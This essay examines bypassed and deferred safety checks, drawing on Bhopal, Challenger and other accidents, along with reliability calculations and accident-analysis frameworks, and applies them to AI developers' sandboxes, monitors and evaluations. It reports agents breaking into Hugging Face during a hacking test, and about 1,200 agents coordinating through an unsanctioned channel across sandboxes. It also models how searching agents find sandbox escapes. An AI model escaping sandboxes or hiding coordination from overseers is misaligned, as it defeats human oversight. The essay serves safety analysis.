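# Bypassed Safety Checks and Deferred Evaluations in AI Accidents

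## What counts as a bypassed or deferred safety check

A bypassed safety check is a protective measure that somebody has switched off, skipped or made ineffective while the work it protects continues. A deferred check is a test or repair that somebody has put off while the system stays in use. Many accidents with AI systems happen only when a routine error starts a problem and a bypassed or deferred check lets it continue. This pattern is much older than AI, and a chemical plant provides a clear example.

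### The Bhopal gas release

In early December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American Union Carbide Corporation. The tank held 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and heats up when it meets water. Late on 2 December the pressure began to climb, and soon after midnight a safety valve opened and a cloud of gas drifted over the housing next to the plant. About 2,000 people died within a short period, according to the British safety regulator HSE's summary, *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives 3,800 immediate deaths and cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days.

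The designers had included four safeguards against a leak. A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the MIC at about 0°C, cold enough to slow a reaction, and an alarm was meant to sound if the tank grew too warm. A scrubber (a tower of circulating caustic soda) could neutralise escaping vapour, and a flare could burn it. On the night of the release, all four were off, disconnected or on standby.

The most detailed timeline is in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a digest of the report that Union Carbide Corporation published that March. Staff shut down the refrigeration in June 1984, after which the tank stayed at roughly 15 to 20°C. They disconnected the temperature alarm and did not reset it for the warmer tank. On 23 October, when the plant stopped making MIC, they put the scrubber's pump on standby, which meant somebody had to start it by hand. The flare was down for maintenance.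 At 10:20 p.m. on 2 December, the tank pressure was 1.1 bar. At 11 p.m., just after a shift change, an operator read 1.7 bar and took it for normal because the normal range was 1.1 to 2.7 bar. A working temperature alarm might have given a better warning.

This is the company's own account, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. Independent accounts agree with it that the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were out of use, but differ on details. Broughton dates the scrubber's shutdown to three weeks before the release, while the company's timeline puts it at nearly six. It is also unclear whether the scrubber worked on the night of the release. A supervisor tried to start it and saw no flow on the indicator, but the caustic soda was warm the next morning. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) takes this as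 a sign that some of the gas had reacted in the scrubber.

How the water got in is disputed, but every explanation except sabotage involves a mistake in routine work. Workers had been washing nearby pipes without first fitting slip plates, the solid discs that seal one stretch of pipe from the next, and the water may have leaked from there through valves. The company also said it was possible that someone had added the water through the nitrogen line, by mistake or on purpose, and it later settled on sabotage. Broughton reports that numerous independent sources have challenged that theory. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, suspect that the water entered when someone tried to flush a clogged valve on the tank itself.

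According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, staff left so much protection off partly because they did not recognise the hazard that remained once production had stopped. The unit was idle, but the tank was 70% full. The Bulletin attributes the scale of the disaster to the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures", which took place over six months.

### The terms

An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, and "incident" covers both. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, passed after Bhopal and reprinted in part by the National Research Council, similarly require employers to investigate every incident that caused a major accident or could have caused one. An unintended event can still be foreseeable. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied both of NASA's space shuttle losses, writes in *System Effects*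 that both grew out of patterns that had been visible for years, although the dictionary defines an accident as a matter of chance.

An ordinary fault is a routine error that every organisation makes, such as a bug, a wrong setting, a misread label or a broken test task. A safety check is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harm. It may be technical, like the scrubber, or procedural, like the rule about slip plates.

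A bypass is a decision or action that leaves a safety check off, skipped or without effect while work continues. Shutting down the refrigeration at the Bhopal plant was a bypass because the tanks still held material that needed cooling. It would not have been one if the plant had emptied the tanks first. A check that was too weak from the start is a design failure, not a bypass. For example, the National Research Council notes that Bhopal's emergency water curtain was never designed for a release as large as the one that occurred. Fixing that failure would have required a bigger curtain, while a bypass can be fixed by stopping work or turning the check back on.

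Deferral means postponing an evaluation or a fix while the system stays in use or development goes on. A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before its developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. The 1990 law sets an equivalent condition for chemical plants by requiring a safety review before they start up new or modified equipment.

### From training to release

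A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developer first trains it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then trains it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Much of this later training involves agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps, such as running a program, reading the result and choosing the next step. Because an agent can do damage during training, developers run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. They may also use a monitor, a person or program that watches a system as it runs and raises alerts.

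An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, it might test whether a model can break into a computer network or whether it stays within the limits of its instructions. Developers often run evaluations on snapshots of the model while training continues, and they may bring in outside testers. The results go to whoever decides whether the model passes the next release gate.

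A developer's staff usually start using a model for code and research before the public sees it, sometimes giving it access to company systems that no customer would get. Some of the safeguards for customers may not be in place yet, in which case safety depends mostly on the sandbox, the access rules and the monitor.

Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. At release, the developer adds an outer layer of classifiers, which are models that label requests or outputs as harmful so that software can block them. The developer continues monitoring and making repairs after release.

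Many AI models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an action or an answer. A monitor can search this text for signs that an agent is about to stray from its task, a source of evidence that a chemical plant doesn't provide. The text may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour, so a chain of thought without such signs is weak evidence of safety.

In practice, training, evaluation and use overlap. A model that passed its evaluations in March may have had six more weeks of training by the time staff start to use it, and someone has to judge whether the old results still apply. Repeating the tests takes time, so there is always a reason to defer them.

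### Four kinds of shortcut

Bypasses and deferrals in AI development take four main forms:

- A disabled monitor: engineers mute an alert on agents' network traffic because it goes off too often, and the agents keep running.
- A deferred evaluation: a company gives its staff a new model on Monday and schedules the hacking test for the end of the month.
- A relaxed release gate: company policy calls for two clean rounds of outside testing, and managers accept one because the launch date is close.
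- A postponed fix: a tester reports that agents can reach the internet from a sandbox, and the repair waits in a queue while the sandbox stays in service.

Each kind of bypass or deferral leaves different evidence. Muting an alert changes a setting, and a log may record the change. A deferred evaluation may leave only a missing result. A relaxed gate can look like a pass, because the model did meet the condition in force at the time. A postponed fix tends to be the most awkward for the organisation afterwards, because someone had already documented the problem.

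Bhopal had at least one clear case of a disabled monitor, the disconnected temperature alarm. The flare is close to a case of a postponed fix. A corroded pipe had put it out of service, by HSE's account for about three months, with MIC on site the whole time.

### Authorised, unauthorised, accidental and forgotten bypasses

Some bypasses are necessary. Suppose a developer wants to know the most damage a model could do as a hacker. If the model refuses half the tasks, the score reflects its willingness as well as its ability, and the developer may underestimate the danger. The test has to run without refusals, and usually without the classifiers too. But removing these checks also removes their protection, even when there is a good reason to do it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability in July 2026. Engineers in older industries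 replace a disabled check with a temporary safeguard, called a compensating measure. For a hacking test, that could be a stricter sandbox, or a person who watches the run live and can stop it.

An authorised bypass has an owner and a reason, and it should have an end date. It can still be unsafe. Uber had deliberately disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In an unauthorised bypass, someone turns the check off without the authority to make that decision. In an accidental bypass, nobody decides to turn the check off. For example, an engineer might move a group of agents to new servers while the monitor still covers only the old ones.

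Forgotten bypasses begin as sensible, often authorised decisions but stay in place after the reason for them has gone. The Bhopal alarm looks like an example. With the refrigeration off, the tank was presumably too warm for the alarm's old setting, so disconnecting the alarm made some sense. The failure was that nobody then set it to a higher temperature and reconnected it.

A bypass is therefore not in itself misconduct, and an investigator who starts by looking for a culprit can badly misread the evidence. Vaughan made this mistake at first, and her account of it is one of the more useful parts of the accident literature.

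### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber-like seals, called O-rings, failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F. A presidential commission criticised NASA's "flawed decision making" and listed rules that its managers had broken.

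Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that those broken rules drew her to the case because she wanted an example of an organisation that violates rules to reach its goals. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she compared the three most controversial violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules.

NASA's "launch constraint" on the shuttle boosters is directly relevant to release gates. Managers imposed it in 1985 after a flight with extensive O-ring damage, and the booster project manager then waived it for every later flight before Challenger. Members of the commission that investigated the accident were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review, and a launch constraint was meant to ensure that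 review took place. It is arguable whether this was a bypass, because the review did happen but never stopped a flight. NASA also repeatedly delayed the permanent repair of the booster joint, which was clearly a deferral.

Vaughan calls the underlying process normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a rule or standard comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed it. At NASA this happened through engineering analysis. Engineers found erosion on an O-ring after a flight and at first treated it as a sign of danger. They studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much, and set a numerical limit. After the next shuttle returned safely, the limit became a precedent for flying with the same damage. Over several years they accepted more and more erosion. Some flights came back with no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked, and once damage became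 frequent it no longer drew much attention.

Budget and schedule pressures had the same effect. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a parachute failure would sink an expensive rocket, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." Senior reviewers were poorly placed to object, because the risk assessment began as thick packs of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review but had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top.

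Not everyone accepted this account. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, had compared the launches to Russian roulette because NASA treated each safe return as grounds for the next attempt. Vaughan replies that the phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked him, came from a formal NASA procedure and appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts too. That answers the charge of recklessness, but it is a weaker answer to his main complaint, that a safe return is poor evidence of a safe design. Vaughan herself counts those safe returns among the things that misled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, had a different objection after reading her draft: "You make us sound like puppets." He has a point, because people who followed the rules as they understood them may still have been able to act otherwise, as he had tried to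 do.

The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing. The investigation board found the same pattern. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and engineers had come to regard the strikes as normal. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its finding is not fully independent support for her theory, but the history of the foam strikes does not depend on her.

The same process occurred at Bhopal, about fourteen months before the loss of Challenger. Bloch and Vaughen trace it to the plant's transfer pumps, which staff stopped using, probably because they were unreliable. Staff instead used nitrogen pressure to push the MIC out of the tank. To build up the pressure, they had to close a vent valve, which cut off the nitrogen flow that had kept moist air out of the vent pipes. The pipes rusted, and the rust turned MIC vapour into a solid that clogged them. Staff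 began washing the pipes out with water, although the plant's designers had been so wary of water that they had kept it out of the cooling system in case of a leak. Indian government scientists reported in 1985 that the workforce had accepted the washing as "a routine procedure".

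## How a missing check turns an ordinary fault into an accident

At Bhopal, all four safeguards were out of action when water got into the tank. Most ordinary faults do far less damage because at least one check catches them. A simple probability calculation shows how quickly that protection shrinks when a check is missing.

### Three checks in a row

Suppose an AI developer tests its agents in a sandbox, and an engineer occasionally gets a setting wrong in a way that could let an agent reach outside systems. Three checks can prevent that fault from causing harm. A colleague reviews the settings before each run and misses one fault in ten, the sandbox's own barriers fail to stop one in ten, and a monitor misses one in twenty. The numbers here and in later versions of this example are illustrative.

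If the checks fail independently, the chance that a fault gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so five out of 10,000 faults get through. With the monitor off, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 100 get through. That is twenty times as many, even though the engineers make no more mistakes.

The factor of twenty is 1 divided by the monitor's miss rate of 0.05, so it doesn't depend on how good the review and the sandbox are. Skipping a good check increases escapes more than skipping a poor one. Skipping the review instead of the monitor would multiply escapes by only ten.

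Now suppose the monitor is off only 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. The average chance of an escape is 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.00098. That is nearly double the original figure, and slightly more than half of the escapes happen during those 18 days.

This average is right only if faults occur evenly through the year, and they often don't. At Bhopal, workers were washing pipes while the plant was idle and the scrubber was on standby. If a quarter of the developer's faults occurred while the monitor was off, the average would be 0.75 × 0.0005 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.0029, almost six times the original. An investigator therefore needs to know how long a bypass lasted and what other work was going on at the time.

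### Shared weaknesses

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if one check's failure does not make the others more likely to fail. In practice, checks tend to share weaknesses. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) defines a common-cause failure as two or more components failing concurrently through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever links the components.

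Such links are easy to create in an AI company. If one administrator account controls both the sandbox and the monitor, anyone who gets its credentials can disable both. Two classifiers from one supplier may be built on the same model and miss the same requests. A team that configures every layer may rely on the same mistaken assumption in all of them. For example, engineers who wrongly believe that a test network has no route to the internet may not block outside traffic in the sandbox or set an alert for it in the monitor, and may see nothing wrong when they review each other's settings.

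Engineers often allow for these links with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together, and that the rest are independent. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives an example with three identical components, of which at least two must work. Each fails unnoticed at a rate of one failure per million hours, staff test them once a year, and β is 10%. Common causes account for about 87% of the protection's expected downtime, because independent failures disable it only when at least two overlap.

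The three checks in the AI example have different miss rates, so β has to be defined slightly differently. Any fault that gets past all three must get past the monitor, so β can be the share of the monitor's misses in which a common cause defeats every check. If β is 10%, the chance of such a failure is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Subtracting this from each miss rate leaves 0.095, 0.095 and 0.045 for independent misses, which multiply to about 0.0004. The total chance that a fault gets past all three checks is therefore about 0.0054, nearly eleven times what it would be if the checks were independent. With the monitor off, the chance that a fault gets past the other two is 0.005 + 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.014.

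| Monitor | Escapes per 10,000 faults, independent checks | Escapes per 10,000 faults, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 5 | 54 |
| Off 5% of the time | about 10 | 58 |
| Always off | 100 | 140 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Switching off the monitor now multiplies the escapes by 2.6 instead of twenty, because the monitor would have missed many of those faults anyway. An investigator who wrongly assumes that the checks fail independently will underestimate the risk with every check on and overestimate how much the bypass added to it.

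When analysts at the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, judge how serious a lapse at a power plant was, they adjust the failure probability of the affected component. They also adjust the probability that all its duplicates fail together, because the same lapse could have affected them too. In the NRC's experience, this greater potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of a lapse's significance. Similarly, an AI developer that finds one wrongly configured sandbox could ask who configured the others, since they may have the same error.

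### Checks that fail unnoticed

Someone has to act to bypass a check, but a check can also stop working without anyone knowing. If a monitor no longer receives the agents' logs, it raises no alerts, just as it would if nothing were wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that such a hidden failure lasts until the check is next tested or actually needed, whichever comes first. If it is needed first, an accident may reveal the failure.

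The standard formula for the average share of time that such a check is out of action is about λτ/2, where λ (lambda) is the check's failure rate per day and τ (tau) is the number of days between tests. The chance that the check has failed by day t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one, so its average is about λτ/2. The half appears because a check that fails between two tests fails, on average, midway between them and stays out of action until the next test.

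If a check fails at an illustrative rate of 0.002 a day, or about once in 500 days, testing it every 30 days leaves it out of action for about 0.03 of the time (0.002 × 30 / 2). Testing it every 90 days raises this to about 0.09. (The exact values are about 0.029 and 0.085.) If this check is the monitor in the earlier example and all checks are independent, postponing the test in this way raises the escapes from about 8 to about 14 per 10,000 faults, even though nobody has switched anything off.

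Known failures in a safety system can do more damage than hidden ones if work continues during the repair. Lundteigen and Rausand consider two duplicate safety systems, tested yearly, either of which can protect the plant alone. Hidden failures leave the plant unprotected for about 0.003% of the time. If the operators disconnect both systems for a month whenever one needs repair, and keep the plant running, it is unprotected for about another 0.15% of the time, or 57 times as much. An AI developer that keeps using a faulty sandbox while the repair waits in a queue is in a similar position.

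The test-interval formula also works well for protective software. A developer can insert a forbidden but harmless action and see whether the monitor raises an alert, much as a plant engineer tests a valve. More frequent tests shorten the time that a failed monitor goes unnoticed.

The formula applies less well to evaluations of the model itself, where the hidden problem is that the model has acquired an ability or habit the existing safeguards cannot handle. A longer gap between evaluations still gives that problem more time to go unnoticed. But the formula depends on a constant failure rate, and a model changes between tests, often becoming more capable. A week of heavy training may matter more than a month in which the model doesn't change, so the amount of training since the last evaluation measures the gap better than the number of days.

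The formula also requires each test to leave the equipment "as good as new". A valve test can meet that condition because engineers repair any fault they find. An evaluation only produces a result, and a model that does badly stays as it was until someone retrains it, restricts it or strengthens the safeguards around it.

Finally, a test can reveal only the defects it covers. Engineering lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare account for this by adding a term, Q₀, for the chance of a defect that the test never examines. Ignoring the time spent on testing and repair, the average becomes Q₀ + (1 − Q₀)λτ/2. With an illustrative Q₀ of 0.2, testing every 90 days gives about 0.27 and testing every 30 days gives about 0.22. More frequent testing can't bring the average below 0.2, because repeating the same test misses the same defects. For AI models, Q₀ could easily be the largest term.

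### Agents that search for openings

Unlike a wrong setting, an agent trying to finish a task may search for a gap in the next layer of checks. When one route fails, it may try another, and it can combine several small weaknesses that would be harmless separately. The chance that each attempt succeeds therefore matters less than the number of attempts.

Suppose each attempt has a 0.001 chance of finding a way out of a sandbox. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,200 of them all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 0.30, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.70. That chance passes one half after 693 attempts. A sandbox that stops 99.9% of attempts is therefore a poor barrier if a developer runs thousands of agents against it.

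The number 1,200 matches one from a real incident. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was one of three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents that used an unsanctioned shared channel at about 1,200, although they were in separate sandboxes. The 0.70 is not an estimate for that incident, because each agent could make many attempts and the attempts were not independent.

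Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to think of the same ideas and fail in the same places. Suppose that only one sandbox design in ten has a weakness the model can find, and that each attempt on such a design has a 0.01 chance of success. The average chance per attempt is 0.001, but the chance that any of 1,200 attempts on a single design succeeds is only about 0.10, because nine designs in ten have no weakness that any copy can find. If the design does have one, at least one attempt is almost certain to succeed, and about 12 of the 1,200 will.

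Agents that share their findings can avoid dead ends and build on each other's partial successes, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Once one agent finds an opening, the others can use it without searching. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a channel, so a developer could no longer count the sandboxes as separate barriers.

A searching agent also makes short bypasses more dangerous. The earlier average for a monitor that is off 5% of the time treats faults as if they arrived at random. Agents that try continually will also make attempts while the monitor is off, and a thousand of them can make many attempts in one afternoon. The number of attempts made while a check was off therefore measures exposure better than the number of hours it was off.

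### The dispute over the numbers

All these calculations need probabilities, and nobody has good ones for most AI failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects such estimates even for more familiar machines. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she argues that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy, because historical data describe older systems and people change how they use new ones. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the odds of an accident from the sequences of failures that could lead to it. She writes that researchers have evaluated PRA scientifically only a few times, with poor results each time.

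Her criticism of redundancy is especially relevant to AI. Duplicate parts protect against random wear, but software does not wear out, and a second copy has any design flaw the first one has. In the beta-factor model, β is close to 1 for such flaws, and two copies of a classifier that misses one request in ten still miss one in ten together.

Leveson's main example is the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessors rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and they counted only duplicate hardware and careful software development as protection. They also rated a loss of external communications as fairly unlikely, although lost communication had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. Leveson's group applied STPA, her own hazard analysis method based on an accident model called STAMP, and found realistic ways for each of the supposedly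 improbable failures to occur. She calls this evidence anecdotal, and she has a stake in STPA, but the omissions she lists are specific.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They warn that organisations multiply low failure probabilities for separate components, often relying on the manufacturer's claims, and then ignore the risk because the result is so small. The three-check example could lead readers into the same mistake. Kroll and colleagues also object to the Swiss cheese model, which pictures each safety check as a slice with holes, because it treats failures as random. They argue that accidents can happen when every component works as its designers intended, so a developer cannot show that a system is safe by testing its filters one at a time.

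In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who advised the NRC on reactor safety, had already answered the claim that analysts cannot realistically calculate such probabilities. He argued that analysts of rare events must use expert judgement as well as data, and that they should report their uncertainty and submit to independent review. They do this work to learn how a system can fail and which failures matter most. For example, an older method had put 106 scenarios for the space shuttle's auxiliary power units on a list of critical items. A quantitative study found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were not on the list.

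Apostolakis's defence of the absolute numbers is less convincing. He cites an early estimate that NASA would lose a shuttle once in every 76 to 230 flights. By 2003 it had lost two in 113, or about one in 57. Two losses are too few to refute the estimate, but they don't give it much support. He also concedes that these methods handle software failures, design errors and safety culture badly or not at all, which are most of what can go wrong at an AI company.

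In *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, Youngblood and Dezfuli accept that new spacecraft need probabilistic risk assessment, but they think it too simplistic to take an estimate at face value and compare it with a threshold for what is safe enough. On that view, an AI developer should not approve a launch just because someone has calculated a 0.0005 chance of escape.

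The ratios are more reliable than the totals because many of the unknown quantities cancel out. If the checks are independent, removing the monitor multiplies the number of faults that escape by twenty, whether the review misses one fault in ten or one in three. Common causes reduce that factor, perhaps by an unknown amount, but the developer can still measure the monitor's own miss rate by planting known faults. Tripling the time between tests roughly triples the hidden downtime when λτ is small. Leveson prefers assessors to judge the strength of the controls rather than the likelihood of an accident, and a missing check also counts against a system under her approach.

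If faults arrive at a steady rate, muting a monitor for a month rather than a day means that, on average, about thirty times as many faults occur while it is muted, however rare they are. A manager can use this ratio to choose between the two, but not to decide whether the original risk was acceptable.

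## Choosing an accident analysis framework

An investigator has to find out which checks were missing, and why, before anyone can calculate what they contributed to an accident. The answer depends partly on the investigator's accident model, a general picture of how accidents happen. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the model's assumptions shape the steps of an analysis and so its results, and people who use a technique can easily overlook this. Safety researchers have several such models, with different accounts of what a bypass is.

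An invented example makes the differences easier to see. An AI developer runs coding agents on its internal systems, and a monitor raises an alert whenever an agent deletes many records at once. On a Monday, an engineer prepares a load test, whose heavy traffic would set off thousands of false alerts. She mutes the monitor with her manager's approval and opens a ticket that reads "restore after test". The test ends on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she moves to another project. Nine days later, a colleague sets up an account for a new group of agents and lets it change a customer database that it only needs to read. An agent clearing old test data deletes customer records for six hours, until a customer complains.

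An investigator would have to go looking for three other relevant facts. The company's status page shows a muted monitor in green, the same colour as a working monitor that has detected no problems. In the spring, managers cancelled a weekly review of muted alerts to free up time for a product launch. After three earlier load tests, engineers had left the monitor off for several days without any harm.

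### The Swiss cheese model and HFACS

James Reason, a British psychologist, developed the Swiss cheese model around 1990. Each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors and rule violations by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, such as poor management decisions or a flawed design, which can go unnoticed for months. Reason wanted investigators to stop blaming the people most directly involved in an accident. *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare, quotes his premise that "errors are to be expected, even in the best organizations".

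The model has no set procedure. In practice, an investigator lists the defences that should have stopped the accident, finds the hole in each and looks for the conditions behind it. In the example, the muted monitor is an obvious hole, and a board of directors would understand a diagram of it. But the diagram doesn't explain why the monitor stayed muted for ten days after the test ended. It also suggests that the holes lined up by chance, although the same launch may have led managers to cancel the review and the second engineer to rush the permissions.

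Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, complain that Reason's theory never defines the holes in terms of everyday operations. Their remedy, HFACS, is a list of categories that they first drew up from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. It has four levels, and an investigator works backwards through them from the accident:

- Unsafe acts are what people did or failed to do. They include errors of skill, decision and perception, and also violations, which may be routine or exceptional.
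- Preconditions are the circumstances that made those acts more likely, such as tiredness or poor communication.
- Unsafe supervision covers failures by the people in charge of the work, such as pairing two inexperienced pilots for a difficult flight.
- Organisational influences include budget cuts and other decisions that limit what supervisors can do.

An HFACS analyst would probably not class the muting as an unsafe act, because the engineer had permission and a good reason. The failure to restore the monitor fits that category better, since Shappell and Wiegmann count forgotten intentions and omitted checklist items as memory failures, a type of skill-based error. The manager's approval of the muting without an end date belongs under supervision, and the cancelled review belongs under organisational influences.

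The classification gets harder if the company had a rule that engineers must restore monitors within a day. The three earlier lapses would then look like routine violations, which are habitual and often tolerated by managers. But Shappell and Wiegmann define a violation as "willful disregard" of the rules, and forgetting is not willful. The analyst has to choose between two labels with very different consequences for the engineer, often with little evidence of what she intended.

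HFACS is most useful for a large set of incidents. If a company codes 200 incidents the same way and 40 involve forgetting to restore a safety check, it has found a problem that no single investigation would reveal. For one accident, the categories show less about how the causes affected each other. The green status page matters because it hid the lapse from everyone who might have corrected it, and a list of codes can easily omit that connection. The agent is also hard to classify because HFACS covers human acts, and some of the aviation categories, such as spatial disorientation, mean little in a software company.

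### AcciMap and the drift toward the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes safety as the work of people at many levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and the hazardous work itself. Laws and plans pass down through these levels, while incident reports and logs pass up. Rasmussen objects that a different academic discipline studies each level, so few people study how a decision at one level affects the others.

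He also explains why work tends to become less safe. Staff have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. Managers push them towards efficiency, away from the boundary where the company would fail financially. Staff also prefer less effort, which moves them away from the boundary where the workload becomes unacceptable. Together, these pressures move the work towards a third boundary, beyond which it is no longer safe. Safety campaigns push the other way, but the cost and workload pressures remain when a campaign ends.

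Rasmussen cites court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, as evidence that such accidents come from this steady migration rather than a coincidence of independent failures. If he is right, multiplying the miss rates of separate checks is wrong even when the checks share no software or password, because one budget cut can weaken all of them over months without anyone deciding to remove them.

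Rasmussen's most detailed illustration is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the accident includes the ship's design, the harbour berths, excess passengers, pressure on the timetable and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments had each made a decision that suited their own part of the business, and none of them could see how their decision affected the defences that others relied on.

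Rasmussen's account complements normalization of deviance because it covers the pressures that lead people to first depart from the rules. One weakness is that nearly every company is under pressure to cut costs and effort, including those that never have a serious accident, so an investigator can always tell a story of drift afterwards. To support that story, the investigator needs dated evidence that a check became weaker and that a particular pressure was the reason.

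Researchers usually cite Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, for AcciMap, the diagram that grew out of this work. The investigator draws a row for each level and puts the accident at the bottom. The investigator then places each contributing decision or condition in the row of the people responsible for it and draws arrows to show which influenced which.

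In the example, the whole diagram fits on one page. The deletion and the muted monitor go near the bottom, with the manager's open-ended approval above them, then the cancelled weekly review, then the launch date. Arrows might run from the launch date to both the cancelled review and the rushed permissions, showing a common cause that would not appear in a list of failed defences.

But an AcciMap's arrows are loosely defined. "Influenced" can mean anything from a direct order to a vague atmosphere, so two investigators may draw different maps from the same evidence. They may also speculate to avoid leaving a higher row empty, for example by adding "weak regulation." An AcciMap also has no standard place for what people knew at the time, so investigators could easily leave out the green status page.

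### STAMP, STPA and CAST

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even if no part has broken.

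Engineers use STPA, the hazard analysis based on this model, before an accident. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the four steps:

1. Define the losses that nobody will accept and the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each control action and work out when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: nobody takes the action when it is needed, someone takes it when it is harmful, the timing or order is wrong, or it lasts too long or too short a time.
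4. Work out why each of these might happen.

The third step is especially useful for analyzing bypasses. In the example, muting the monitor on Monday was reasonable, but it became unsafe because it lasted too long. An engineer who did this analysis before the test would have had to ask what would end the muting, and a ticket with no date is clearly a poor answer.

CAST is the counterpart for use after an accident. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the analysis into five parts. The investigator gathers the basic facts, draws the control structure that was meant to prevent the loss, and examines how each controller contributed to the loss and why its behaviour seemed right at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, and draws up recommendations.

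A CAST investigator would soon examine the status page. The staff on duty could have restored the monitor, but the page showed it in green, meaning it was working, so they had no reason to. The engineer who set up the agents' account may also have been less careful because he thought a monitor would catch any mistake. Neither point depends on anyone being lazy or dishonest, and both suggest a simple fix, which is to show muted monitors in a different colour.

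An analysis this deep takes time and requires interviews and design documents that an outsider may never get. It also covers only what is in the diagram, so if the investigator leaves out the managers who set the launch date, the analysis will not include the pressure they applied. CAST also does not measure how much each weakness contributed, so a decisive weakness can look minor in a long list.

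### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties make some systems especially dangerous. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways operators can't foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another too fast for anyone to step in. He considered some accidents inevitable in systems with both properties, however good the staff, and called them "normal" for that reason.

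Perrow reserved the term "system accident" for several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated, and used "component failure accident" for failures that follow a foreseeable sequence. The invented deletion is probably a component failure accident. The agents acted quickly, so the coupling was tight, but an engineer could have predicted the result of giving agents too much access with nobody watching for deletions.

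Perrow's theory is more useful when a company chooses a remedy. He warned that extra safety devices add complexity and can create new ways to fail. The obvious remedy for this accident is to add a second monitor that watches the first. But the second monitor would also have raised false alerts during the load test, and the engineer would have had to mute both.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with few accidents, are more optimistic about added controls. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson in this dispute. She thinks an extra control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, but that designing out the hazard is better. In the example, the company could give the agents accounts that cannot delete customer records, and a muted monitor would then matter much less.

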